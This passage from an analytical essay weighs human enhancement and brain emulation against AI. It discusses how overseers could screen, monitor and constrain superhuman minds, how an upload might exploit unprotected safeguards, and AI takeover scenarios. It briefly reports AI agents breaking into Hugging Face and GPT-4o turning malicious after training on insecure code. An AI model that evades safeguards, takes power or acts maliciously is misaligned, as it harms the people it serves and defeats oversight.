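A survey at a single point in time can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but other evidence also suggests they were. Newly diagnosed patients who have not yet taken medication show these problems no more often than healthy people. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg and found the problems in 15.4% of agonist users and 6.9% of other patients. The problems also became more common among agonist users over two years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that the risk rose with the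 dose among patients in Spain.

The likely cause is that early Parkinson's mostly damages a region that governs movement and habit and largely spares a neighbouring region that responds to reward, so a dose that restores movement may overstimulate the healthy region. Untreated patients learn normally from punishment and poorly from reward, and an agonist reverses this. A drug for intelligence could easily have the same sort of side effect, since no brain chemical is involved only in thinking.

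All four vices are familiar, so in one sense these patients became no harder to understand. There was even some warning, since those with a family history of gambling problems had about twice the odds of developing a disorder, according to MDedge, a medical news service. But someone who knew a patient as a careful saver would have predicted his conduct badly, and the patient might not have corrected them, because patients often deny or play down these disorders. In one small group that doctors followed for four years, 39% of the patients on agonists who had no disorder at the start developed one, typically after almost two years. A six-month trial of a new drug on volunteers would have missed most of these cases.

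Deterring a dangerous mind, or bargaining with it, relies on it caring about losses as much as gains. The patients' loss of learning from punishment suggests that a drug can make people care less about losses relative to gains without lowering their intelligence. This is only tentative evidence, because learning from losses in a laboratory game differs from taking a threat seriously.

The disorders often fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug, which makes enhancement by drugs safer than a permanent change. But some patients can't stop because withdrawal brings panic attacks, depression and cravings. An enhanced researcher whose abilities depended on a drug would have another reason not to stop taking it.

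This evidence comes from ill and mostly older people taking doses meant to treat a disease. More than four in five of the patients on agonists had none of the four disorders. We can't assume that healthy volunteers on a mild stimulant would behave like these patients, but we also can't assume that a drug strong enough to add 30 IQ points would change nothing else.

### Electrodes and personality

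Surgeons can also treat Parkinson's with deep brain stimulation, using implanted electrodes to send pulses into a small region that helps control movement. Impulse-control disorders mostly improve after the operation, probably because patients can take less medication. In a minority, the stimulation itself may cause a disorder or make one worse. Patients also choose more impulsively between closely matched options when the stimulator is on, regardless of their medication.

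Researchers disagree about whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported interviews with 29 patients before and after surgery. The patients moved much better, but about two-thirds said they felt strange to themselves, and many marriages went through a crisis. Philosophers wrote a great deal about such reports, but in 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the claim that stimulation alters the self. They described the debate as a speculative bubble, though they still thought patients' experiences raised a serious ethical concern.

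Both groups could be right. Someone who recovers after years of disability no longer needs his wife as a nurse, and he may want a different life even if the current has not affected his motives. An enhanced person would also have new abilities, new admirers and perhaps new colleagues, so a change in her conduct wouldn't prove that changes in her brain had altered what she cared about, though the cause might not matter much to the people around her.

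In 2004, doctors described a Dutch patient who could move only with brain stimulation, which made him manic. No drug controlled the mania. With the stimulator off, he was of sound mind but bedridden. The doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Before enhancing a volunteer, a project would need to agree with her on whether her original or enhanced self could decide to reverse the enhancement.

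### Genes for ability and genes for temperament

Parents who select an embryo for one trait also shift other traits, because many genetic variants affect more than one. Geneticists measure this overlap with a *genetic correlation*, which is 1 if the genetic influences on two traits match completely, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the variants that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

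Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, studied what besides cognitive ability helps people stay in education. They took the genetic influences on years of schooling, from an earlier study of 1.1 million people, and subtracted the genetic influences on a cognitive test, from an earlier study of about 258,000. The remainder, which they called non-cognitive, made up 57% of the genetic variation in schooling. They then compared both parts with other traits.

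| Trait | Genetic correlation with cognitive performance | Genetic correlation with the non-cognitive part of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness | −0.25 to −0.12 | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Tolerance of risk | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 | 0.26 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 0.05 | 0.31 |

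A clinic that selected embryos for cognitive test performance would therefore tend to produce slightly more cautious and slightly less agreeable children, with a lower risk of schizophrenia. If it selected instead for the other traits that keep people in school, the children would tend to be a little more agreeable but have a higher risk of several mental illnesses. Paige Harden, one of the researchers, told Columbia Public Health that the result is a warning against simply calling genetic variants good or bad.

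These side effects are tiny for small enhancements. If two traits are equally heritable, selection that shifts the first by some amount should shift the second by that amount times their genetic correlation. Suppose selection adds 5 IQ points, a third of a standard deviation, and the genetic correlation between IQ and agreeableness is −0.2. Agreeableness then falls by 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07 standard deviations. A child who would have been average ends up more agreeable than 47% of people instead of 50%, which nobody would notice. A gain of 50 points would lower agreeableness by 0.67 standard deviations and leave the same child more agreeable than only 25% of people.

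The second figure assumes that effects keep adding up linearly far outside the measured range. The correlations themselves are also uncertain. The cognitive test was short and missed some of what intelligence tests measure, so the supposedly non-cognitive part still had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with childhood IQ. For that reason *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* calls the name "non-cognitive" a misnomer. A later study, *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, repeated the subtraction with additional measures, including memory and reaction time. Demange and colleagues used only people of European ancestry, most of whom went to school in the late twentieth century, and another school system might reward other temperaments.

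Defenders of modest embryo selection can argue that it doesn't create a kind of person who was previously impossible, because each embryo is a child the couple might have had anyway. This argument fails for radical methods, which would edit thousands of genetic variants or repeat selection over several laboratory generations to combine more favourable variants than any human has carried.

### What society loses with people it has never met

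Benson-Tilsen favours amplification, but his second post lists every reason he can think of why it might increase the danger from AI. He thinks many of these reasons are false or overstated, though some give him real pause. One reason on his list is that very highly enhanced people would be unlike anyone society has experience with, because of who chooses enhancement, the method used, or the high intelligence itself.

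He suggests that, as a result, society might be less able to instil its values in such people, or to give them friends and a useful place in the world. It might not understand what they were doing, or notice when they were mistaken, overconfident or lying. It might find it harder to punish them for bad behaviour. They might also judge the rest of the world too foolish to leave as it is. Most of these failures could happen even if enhancement left a person's inborn motives unchanged. For example, a child without peers or sympathetic teachers may grow up bitter for familiar human reasons.

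Some of his other worries are about character. People who defy warnings to enhance themselves or their children may be more reckless than average, and the children may inherit or learn that recklessness. Public hostility could make enhanced people selfish or contemptuous of rules, and always being the cleverest person present could make them overconfident. A large first generation might also form a close community whose members shared the same mistakes and seldom corrected one another. These are familiar human reactions, which slightly helps the case for legibility. Parents and teachers could recognise them and act early, which they couldn't do with a drive they had never seen.

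Benson-Tilsen also worries that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. Developers would probably increase IQ, because it is easy to measure. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A reader replied that several million people probably already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, so intelligence may do little to improve judgement about what matters. This is weak evidence about wisdom, since people can disagree with Benson-Tilsen about AI without being foolish, but it suggests that high intelligence leaves people's interests much as they were.

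Long-term research on gifted children supports the view that greater ability leaves human motives recognisable, at least within the range of ability that already exists. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed thousands of Americans who scored exceptionally well on tests at about thirteen. Their lives are unusual mainly in how much they have achieved. They have earned doctorates and patents far more often than other people, and they differ among themselves about how much to give up for work or family.

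Observers may still have trouble reading such people. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. It assumes that people can't easily follow a leader more than about one standard deviation (16 IQ points on the scale he used) above them, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader may criticise him. The leader's influence is then the share of the group who are less intelligent but close enough to follow, minus the share who are more intelligent. If z is how many standard deviations the leader stands above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below that point, then

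influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

This is highest at a z of about 1.2, where 31% of the group can follow the leader and 12% may criticise him. At a z of 3, only about 2% can follow him and almost nobody can criticise him.

Antonakis and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers, mostly in multinational companies, and collected ratings of their leadership. They assumed that subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to get the best ratings. Ratings of good leadership peaked at about 120, close to their prediction. Beyond 128, more intelligent managers clearly had worse ratings, according to The Psychologist, but they weren't rated as using harmful styles more often.

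The ratings measure how managers seemed to others, so they don't show that the cleverest managers led badly. Managers are also a selected group, and someone with a modest test score must have had other strengths to become one, which could make high scorers look worse by comparison. Antonakis and colleagues mention that American presidents judged more brilliant tend to perform better in office but win by narrower margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

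Simonton's assumption about comprehension is worrying for overseers, though the managers' ratings support it only indirectly. If it is roughly right, an enhanced person can become hard to follow when she is one or two standard deviations above her overseers, long before her motives change. Choosing able supervisors could reduce this problem, because the theory concerns the gap between a leader and the group. That might work for a researcher with an IQ of 160, since there are people at that level to hire, but at 190 there would be almost nobody.

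### Fear, loyalty and rivalry among copies

An upload might start with exactly the original's character, but it would lose some of the conditions that human motives depend on, such as having one body and dying once. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examines how this could affect emulated people who have to earn a living.

Suppose an employer saves an upload when it is rested and alert, starts a fresh copy from that save for every short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, since no copy would ever be tired or bored. It would work best with uploads that didn't mind deletion, and some people already seem suited to this. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third thought you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. On views like theirs,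 losing one copy while another from the night before carries on might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, a comparison Shulman takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

Employers would have good reason to favour uploads who accept deletion, and the lineages of these uploads would grow faster. If they started as 1% of all uploads and their numbers grew 5% more each week than everyone else's, they would be a majority in less than two years. Willingness to be deleted, which is rare among people today, would have become the norm without any individual changing her mind. Knowledge of what humans commonly want would then be a poor guide to what uploads commonly want, even if every upload was a perfect copy of somebody.

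Loyalty would change as well. Shulman calls a group of related copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a *superorganism*. Its managers could test one saved copy in staged situations, inspect its software, and then use it to fill every post in an army or police force. They could replace each copy before experience changed its views. Such a force could enforce a treaty, protect a liberal constitution, or sustain a dictatorship indefinitely. Insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of the dictators whose removal Svolik studied. A dictator guarded by loyal copies of one tested person would avoid most of that danger, and everyone else would lose the protection that disloyal insiders provide.

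Tested copies would be easier to predict than human soldiers, but their readiness to die would change calculations about war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, in which the first to strike destroys the other but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism of copies could treat it like any other round of deletions and rebuild its population on captured hardware.

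Uploads would also have something new to fight over, because they would need computers to stay alive. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and destabilising if that time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers are slow, because its effects would arrive more gradually. Speed could also weaken an upload's ties to ordinary people. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience an overseer's one-minute answer as lasting almost seventeen hours.

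Finally, engineers could edit an upload. Shulman expects them to imitate in software the effects of drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. Most of these experiments would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few would make it more productive, and the engineers could delete the failed copies. A change like the one in Parkinson's patients, who became keener on rewards and slower to learn from losses, might well pass as a success if the engineers measured only how much work the copy did.

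Hanson is less worried about edited minds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of uploads, he assumes that brains are too complicated to redesign quickly. Engineers make small adjustments, and the uploads stay recognisably human, although most of them descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. If he is right, the main change in the first years would be in which human motives are common. Whether he is right depends on how much neuroscientists learn while developing emulation, and on how much uploads working as neuroscientists learn afterwards.

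### Pressure to leave human nature behind

Suppose one company runs faithful uploads and refuses to alter them. Another rebuilds its uploads so that they can hold a million things in mind at once instead of about seven, or split into several thinkers and merge again. These uploads become much less like the people we know and much better at their jobs. Unless something protects the first company, it will have to copy the second or close.

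Shulman thinks the pressure could be extreme. Uploads would be so cheap to copy that wages might fall to the price of the hardware needed to run them. A lineage that fell slightly behind could no longer pay for its hardware, so lineages would have to accept changes that raised output even if those changes also risked insanity or different values. He warns that the population could end up with "quite inhuman values". Vinge similarly argued in 1993 that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a superhuman mind less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

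Defenders of emulation answer that governments could ban reckless modification, and that companies with faithful uploads might keep control if they started with a large enough lead. The uploads would also have a strong interest in stopping the race. Shulman expects them to try, and thinks that copies with fixed, tested loyalties would make good treaty inspectors. He suggests choosing and training the first uploads to be benevolent, so that any coordination that follows reflects their values. But by his own argument, coordination would be hard. If an economy of uploads could double in a few weeks, a country that kept strict rules might be helpless against one that had dropped them, unless both accepted the rules at the same time.

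Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this problem by asking for a halt to frontier AI before anything else. They say enhancement can't work as a plan alongside an AI race, because the researchers might need decades. The biological routes are also slow. An edited child takes twenty years to grow up, which gives regulators time to see how the first ones turn out. But a halt to AI would not stop governments from competing over enhanced people. A government that saw a rival adding 10 IQ points to its next generation could add 20, and be less careful about what else it changed.

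### What a grown mind would feel for the original

Vinge also considered what would happen if everything went well. He thought a mind that never grew could not live forever in any interesting sense, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a tape playing on repeat than a person. It would have to grow, and when it had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He expected the grown mind to contain all of the original and a great deal more.

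Growing up gives some reason to hope that enhanced minds would keep recognisable motives. Adults usually remember what it was like to want things as a child, and most treat children kindly, although they seldom let them decide anything important. The comparison is limited because adults and children share a body plan and a society, and every adult expects to become old and dependent. Vinge imagined minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and change how self-aware they were to suit a problem. He thought that ideas of good and evil might not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that can communicate only in limited ways, but he believed that some kind of ethics would still apply.

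Slow enhancement does less to keep motives recognisable than it seems to. It gives observers time to notice a change and stop, which is probably why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for it. But the total change still depends on the number of steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that each upgrade leaves a person's values 99% like what they were before it, and that the differences accumulate. Her values would be about 90% like the original's after ten upgrades, 37% after a hundred, and 5% after three hundred. Neither she nor a friend who had upgraded with her would have noticed anything alarming at any point.

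A person enhanced one or two steps beyond Einstein would still be near the beginning of the series of enhancements, where what people know about human motives is a good guide. She would also be better placed than anyone before her to work out the next step.

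## Does knowing the likely failure help when the mind cannot be constrained?

Enhancement could eventually produce a mind that nobody else can stop, punish or remove. Until then, people can use what they know about its likely failures in five ways.

| Use of foreknowledge | While others can still stop the mind | Once nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to enhance | Dangerous candidates never get the power | Too late to choose again, though the earlier choice still matters |
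| Noticing early signs | Overseers can pause the enhancement | People can hide or try to please the mind |
| Deterring | Overseers can threaten to take away something it values | Nobody can carry out the threat |
| Stopping | Overseers can cut the power or delete copies | Impossible by definition |
| Repairing | Courts can order compensation, and engineers can restore an earlier copy | Possible only if the mind allows it |

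This account is nearly right that once people can no longer constrain a mind, only the choices they made beforehand still matter, but there are some historical exceptions. The Roman emperor Claudius claimed that he had survived the reign of his murderous nephew Caligula by pretending to be stupid. If so, understanding Caligula's suspicion of rivals saved Claudius's life, but it didn't protect the people Caligula killed.

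Understanding can also help people persuade a ruler they can't threaten. In 390, soldiers of the emperor Theodosius massacred thousands of people in Thessalonica. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, refused him communion until he repented, and Theodosius did public penance. Ambrose had no army, but he knew that the emperor was a sincere Christian. His appeal couldn't save the victims, and it worked only because Theodosius already cared about his soul. An unstoppable mind would listen to such an appeal only if it had a conscience, so this exception also depends on people's earlier choice of whom to give power to.

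Early signs of failure are useful only while there is time to act on them. A fast upload could do years of thinking while a committee debated whether to shut it down, so the committee would have to decide in advance which signs should trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Screening candidates

Since so much depends on who gets the power, a project would want to test its candidates. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10% of candidates would abuse unchecked power, and that a test catches 70% of them but wrongly rejects 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 would abuse power, and 30 of them would pass the test. Of the other 900, 720 would pass. So 30 of the 750 who pass, or 4%, would abuse power.

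If the project enhances ten of them, and their characters are independent, the chance that at least one would abuse power is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three. To bring that below 1%, the test would have to catch more than 99% of abusers. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Chance that one person who passes would abuse power | Chance of at least one among ten |
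|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 65% |
| The test described above | 4% | 34% |
| Two such tests, with independent errors | 1.5% | 14% |
| Two such tests, which the same abusers can fool | 5% | 40% |
| One test, but 30% of candidates would abuse power | 14% | 77% |

If the liars who fooled the first test can also fool a second, the second test makes things slightly worse, because it rejects more honest people but none of the liars. The last row may be closer to the truth for volunteers, who are likely to be more ambitious than most people.

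### Why nobody has a test for this

Researchers validate a test by comparing people's scores with what they later do. The nearest cases for unchecked power are dictators, but there have been few of them, and they didn't take personality tests before coming to power.

Psychologists have tests for some relevant traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most tests for these are interviews or self-report questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can lie on both. Psychologists also developed the tests largely by studying people who got caught. A widely used checklist for psychopathy includes cruelty and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone who is cruel, guiltless and self-controlled is probably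 more dangerous than someone with all of these traits, because he can stay out of prison and hide what he is like. *Reimagining Malevolence*, an online primer on such traits, has a similar warning that current tests pick out the most conspicuously harmful people, who are not necessarily the most harmful.

Investigators could assess a candidate in other ways, but each has a weakness. They could interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, as they do before granting a top-secret clearance, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed the interviewees. Tests that hide what they are measuring seem to have low validity. Brain scans might one day reveal someone who feels no distress at another's pain, but to calibrate the scanner, researchers would need scans of successful, undetected sadists, and they can easily find only the ones who have been caught.

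Even an accurate test would not determine how people act on its result. Althaus and Baumann argue that many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin of malevolence, but that without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A trusted test might have changed some minds, but probably not Papen's, since he already knew Hitler was brutal and thought he could benefit from him.

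Any test also measures people before they have power. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that power itself tends to corrupt, and an upload would have a long time to change. In an online discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one commenter said he could easily imagine that hundreds of years of drifting values would turn him into someone he would now find horrifying. A fast upload could live through those centuries within months, so its overseers would have to test it repeatedly, and it would gain experience in passing each time.

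### Whom to upload first

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) sets out a selection procedure partly modelled on how NASA chose its first astronauts. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. It would exclude anyone with a brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence, as well as its own staff and their relatives. Applicants would then take personality tests, made deliberately long and tedious to discourage those who weren't committed. Finally, a small group would live together with the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

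They want someone happy, compassionate, averse to conflict and not much interested in power. They would also like an experienced AI researcher, since the first upload might have to work on safeguards for later ones, and would prefer to upload several people at once in case one went rogue.

The long stay is the best part of this plan, because keeping up a false character for months among watchful people is hard. The exclusions are less useful, since an ambitious liar with a clean record would meet every formal requirement. He would also willingly fill in tedious questionnaires for what Feygin and colleagues call a form of immortality. Someone averse to conflict is less likely to start a war, but also less likely to confront a rogue colleague. Asking for AI researchers limits the pool to a small field in which many candidates would know one another and share the same opinions.

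Everitt and colleagues mention Eth's 2017 proposal to emulate particularly moral people. But most of the evidence that someone is moral comes from her life among people who could oppose her, so it is weak evidence of what she would do when nobody could. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, thought it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal either to the existing order or to the human population. Under a cruel government, being humane would conflict with loyalty to the existing order, and the government would probably be the one choosing between them.

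A project could avoid attracting the ambitious by not asking for volunteers. Althaus and Baumann note that when a state fills its offices by lot or inheritance, the people in power are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, which may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless. In the invented example, if people are drawn at random from a population in which 10% would abuse power, each person who passes the test has a 4% chance of being an abuser. If they are drawn from volunteers, 30% of whom would abuse power, the chance is 14%. But anyone drawn by lot would have to be free to refuse, and many would not want their brain frozen and sliced, so those who agreed would again be a kind of volunteer.

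Embryos can't be interviewed, so screening them for malevolence would have to rely on genes. If parents start using genetic technology to have extraordinarily intelligent children, Althaus and Baumann would also want them to avoid embryos whose genes predict extreme malevolent traits, perhaps the top 1%. They don't advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they think public campaigning for such selection would be premature. Geneticists know little about which variants influence these traits, and a government could use the same method to breed out rebelliousness, which is one of the things that limits its power.

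### Ambition against ambition

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wanted a system that would work even with untrustworthy officials. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its members needed personal motives to use them. The advocate of emulation who in 2010 suggested uploading a thousand professionals at once similarly hoped that the good uploads would restrain the bad ones.

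Whether extra people make a project safer depends on how many bad ones it takes to do the damage. Suppose again that each person who passes the test has a 4% chance of being an abuser. If a single abuser could overpower the other nine, enhancing ten people instead of one would raise the risk from 4% to 34%. If abusers needed a majority to succeed, the risk would fall to less than one in a million. Ten copies of one person are no safer than a single upload, since there is a 4% chance that all ten are abusers.

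The online essay *3. Uploading* predicts that uploads would compete to improve themselves and that whoever improved fastest would dominate everyone else, including the other uploads, so one abuser could be enough. It gives the example of someone who has raised their IQ to 1,000 and then meets a rival with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. IQ scores that high are meaningless, but the point about a head start is sound. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads, each one's abilities double every month, and the abilities of a group simply add up. An upload ten months ahead of the others would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as capable as any of them, and could match the other 999 combined. If doubling took two years, the same lead would require a head start of twenty years, and the others would have time to notice and join forces.

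Power-sharing among peers can fail even when technology plays no part, as it did in Diocletian's empire. Nineteen years after he retired, Constantine, the son of one of his three fellow rulers, defeated the last of his rivals and ruled alone. The American branches of government have shared power for far longer, partly because no president can multiply his abilities while in office.

Peers may also gain more by cooperating than by checking one another. Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* summarises Shulman's argument that uploads would merge into one or a few powerful groups, because coordination brings huge gains and shared values make it easier. Such groups might still balance each other at everyone else's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power between them by each taking a piece of Poland. A balance among uploads would protect biological people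 only if some of the uploads cared about them or needed something from them.

Competition may make uploads less likely to protect people. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues for emulation on the premise that competition is everywhere, so a thinking being needs, above all, a reward system directed at its own survival. If he is right, uploads that spent their time guarding the interests of slower, weaker people would tend to lose ground to uploads that didn't.

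Madison's mutual checks depend on rival ambitions, so they are also useless against a mistake that everyone shares. If the scanning process slightly damaged people's capacity for sympathy, all thousand uploads would be affected, and perhaps none would notice. A team of AI researchers might all believe the same wrong theory about how to make an AI safe.

Shulman worked out one arrangement in some detail. Two powers that distrust each other, each staffed by copies of a different person, would send joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, so neither side could tamper with the inspectors. All members would see the same evidence, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a coded message. Afterwards, engineers would reset the inspectors to an earlier saved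 state so they couldn't take home secrets useful in an attack.

A project could use similar teams to watch its first uploads. This is much better than hoping that good people will outnumber bad ones, because a single honest inspector could expose the rest. It still requires the two sides to be roughly equal when they sign. Somebody also has to own the computers, and an owner who could secretly alter the program would not need to corrupt the inspectors.

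### Cruelty and indifference

If safeguards fail, what the mind wants matters more than whether anyone foresaw it. An AI that cared only about some arbitrary goal might kill everyone for their resources, but it would have no reason to enjoy their pain. Some people do enjoy others' pain. Althaus and Baumann describe how Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims, and how Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Some of this evidence comes from hostile biographies, and Althaus and Baumann accept that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But sadists clearly exist. Althaus and Baumann write that if one controlled the world and could live indefinitely as an upload, nobody would be left to keep his sadism in check.

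Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that we should compare the sort of person who would use AI to seize the world with the sort of AI that would seize it for itself. A person willing to take over is probably more selfish and manipulative than most, and might be vengeful or sadistic. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important way, and its values could be much stranger than any human's, since human values vary less. But a secure ruler has less reason to hurt anyone, so a ruthless person might behave better after winning.

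Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note. Part of his reasoning was that the AI models of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than most people, but he warned that later models would spend much more of their training on completing tasks, which might not teach kindness. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents fits that warning better than it fits his optimistic view.

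Readers disagreed with him in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, because once people have enough to eat, most of what they want, such as love, admiration or fear, has to come from other living people. Another replied that no human has ever held such power, so there is no evidence about what one would do with it. Past conquerors treated some people well because they needed them, but a ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need anyone, and might prefer artificial companions who were funnier and friendlier than real people.

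History gives the first reader's view some support, since even the worst tyrants wanted subjects. That is a reason to expect survivors, but we can infer little from it about how they would live, because a ruler who wants people to cower also needs them alive. The reader thought that even a terrible regime leaves some chance of improvement, while extinction leaves none. That is a good argument if the regime eventually falls, but it is weaker if the ruler doesn't age.

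Whether a human ruler is better than extinction by a machine depends heavily on how bad one thinks extreme suffering is. Suppose, with invented figures, that human extinction scores 0 and an excellent future scores 100. Nineteen out of twenty human rulers would leave a mediocre future that scores 40, and the twentieth would create one so cruel that it scores −X. The average is 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × X, or 38 − 0.05X, which is above 0 as long as X is below 760. Someone who thinks the worst tyranny is only as bad as an excellent future is good should prefer the human ruler, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer the machine, even if they agree completely about human nature.

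The choice is less stark if trained AI can also be cruel. The versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers after training on insecure code seem to have been imitating villains from human writing, and an AI that did the same with real power might be sadistic. Althaus and Baumann add that malevolent traits presumably evolved because they were sometimes advantageous, so an AI that learned by competing with other agents could acquire similar traits. Cruelty still seems less likely in a trained AI than in a human who has fought his way to power, but a trained AI is not guaranteed to be merely indifferent.

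### Safeguards before the power

A defender of human-derived minds can accept nearly all of this and still say that familiarity is most valuable early. Because people know that power tempts people, they can write rules against its abuse before anyone has the power, as Madison and his colleagues did before the first American president took office. A project could require several people's consent before it copied an upload, keep any one person from controlling the hardware, and stop enhancing its researchers while others could still overrule them. These rules are possible because the vices they guard against are familiar, whereas no one could have foreseen, and written a rule against, an AI that turned malicious when a user mentioned a fishing trip.

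Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a version of this defence. They accept that a group of enhanced researchers would have the same problems as any organisation whose members have their own incentives, and that these problems matter more when the group's task is to create superintelligence. But they expect their conditions on selection, pace and institutional design to contain these problems. Since the enhancement would be modest, the institution would keep some power over its members.

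The defence is weaker against a mind that can study the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has ten weak points and can protect only three. If nobody knows where failures usually start, protecting three at random covers 30% of failures on average. If experience shows that three of the ten account for 80% of failures, protecting those three covers 80%. That works well against a flood, which doesn't adapt to the safeguards. A brilliant upload would look for the seven unprotected points and use one of them.

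Safeguards that remove an opportunity altogether are more reliable than safeguards that anticipate a particular move. A limit on an upload's speed, built into hardware the upload can't reach, works whatever the upload is planning. But the same limit would work on a trained AI, and engineers could build it without understanding human vices such as greed.

Human-derived minds have one advantage here because the candidate exists before the enhancement and can help design the safeguards. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. He could do this because he knew beforehand what the song would make him want. A well-meaning volunteer could tell the project what tempts her, agree to limits that she might later resent, and give people she trusts the power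 to restore an earlier copy of her. But the ropes held Odysseus because the song made him no stronger or cleverer, whereas the volunteer, once enhanced, might find a way out of all these safeguards.

There may be plenty of time to prepare, at least for emulation. Mineault and colleagues report that a recent workshop judged emulation potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. Althaus and Baumann think better tests would be worthwhile even if only a few companies or government departments adopted them. Their use would also begin to supply the missing evidence, because researchers could compare the scores of people entering powerful jobs with how they behaved over the following decades. Those people could still be dismissed or prosecuted, so researchers would learn how well the tests predict the abuse of limited power,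 but a project would still have to guess how well they predict the abuse of unchecked power.
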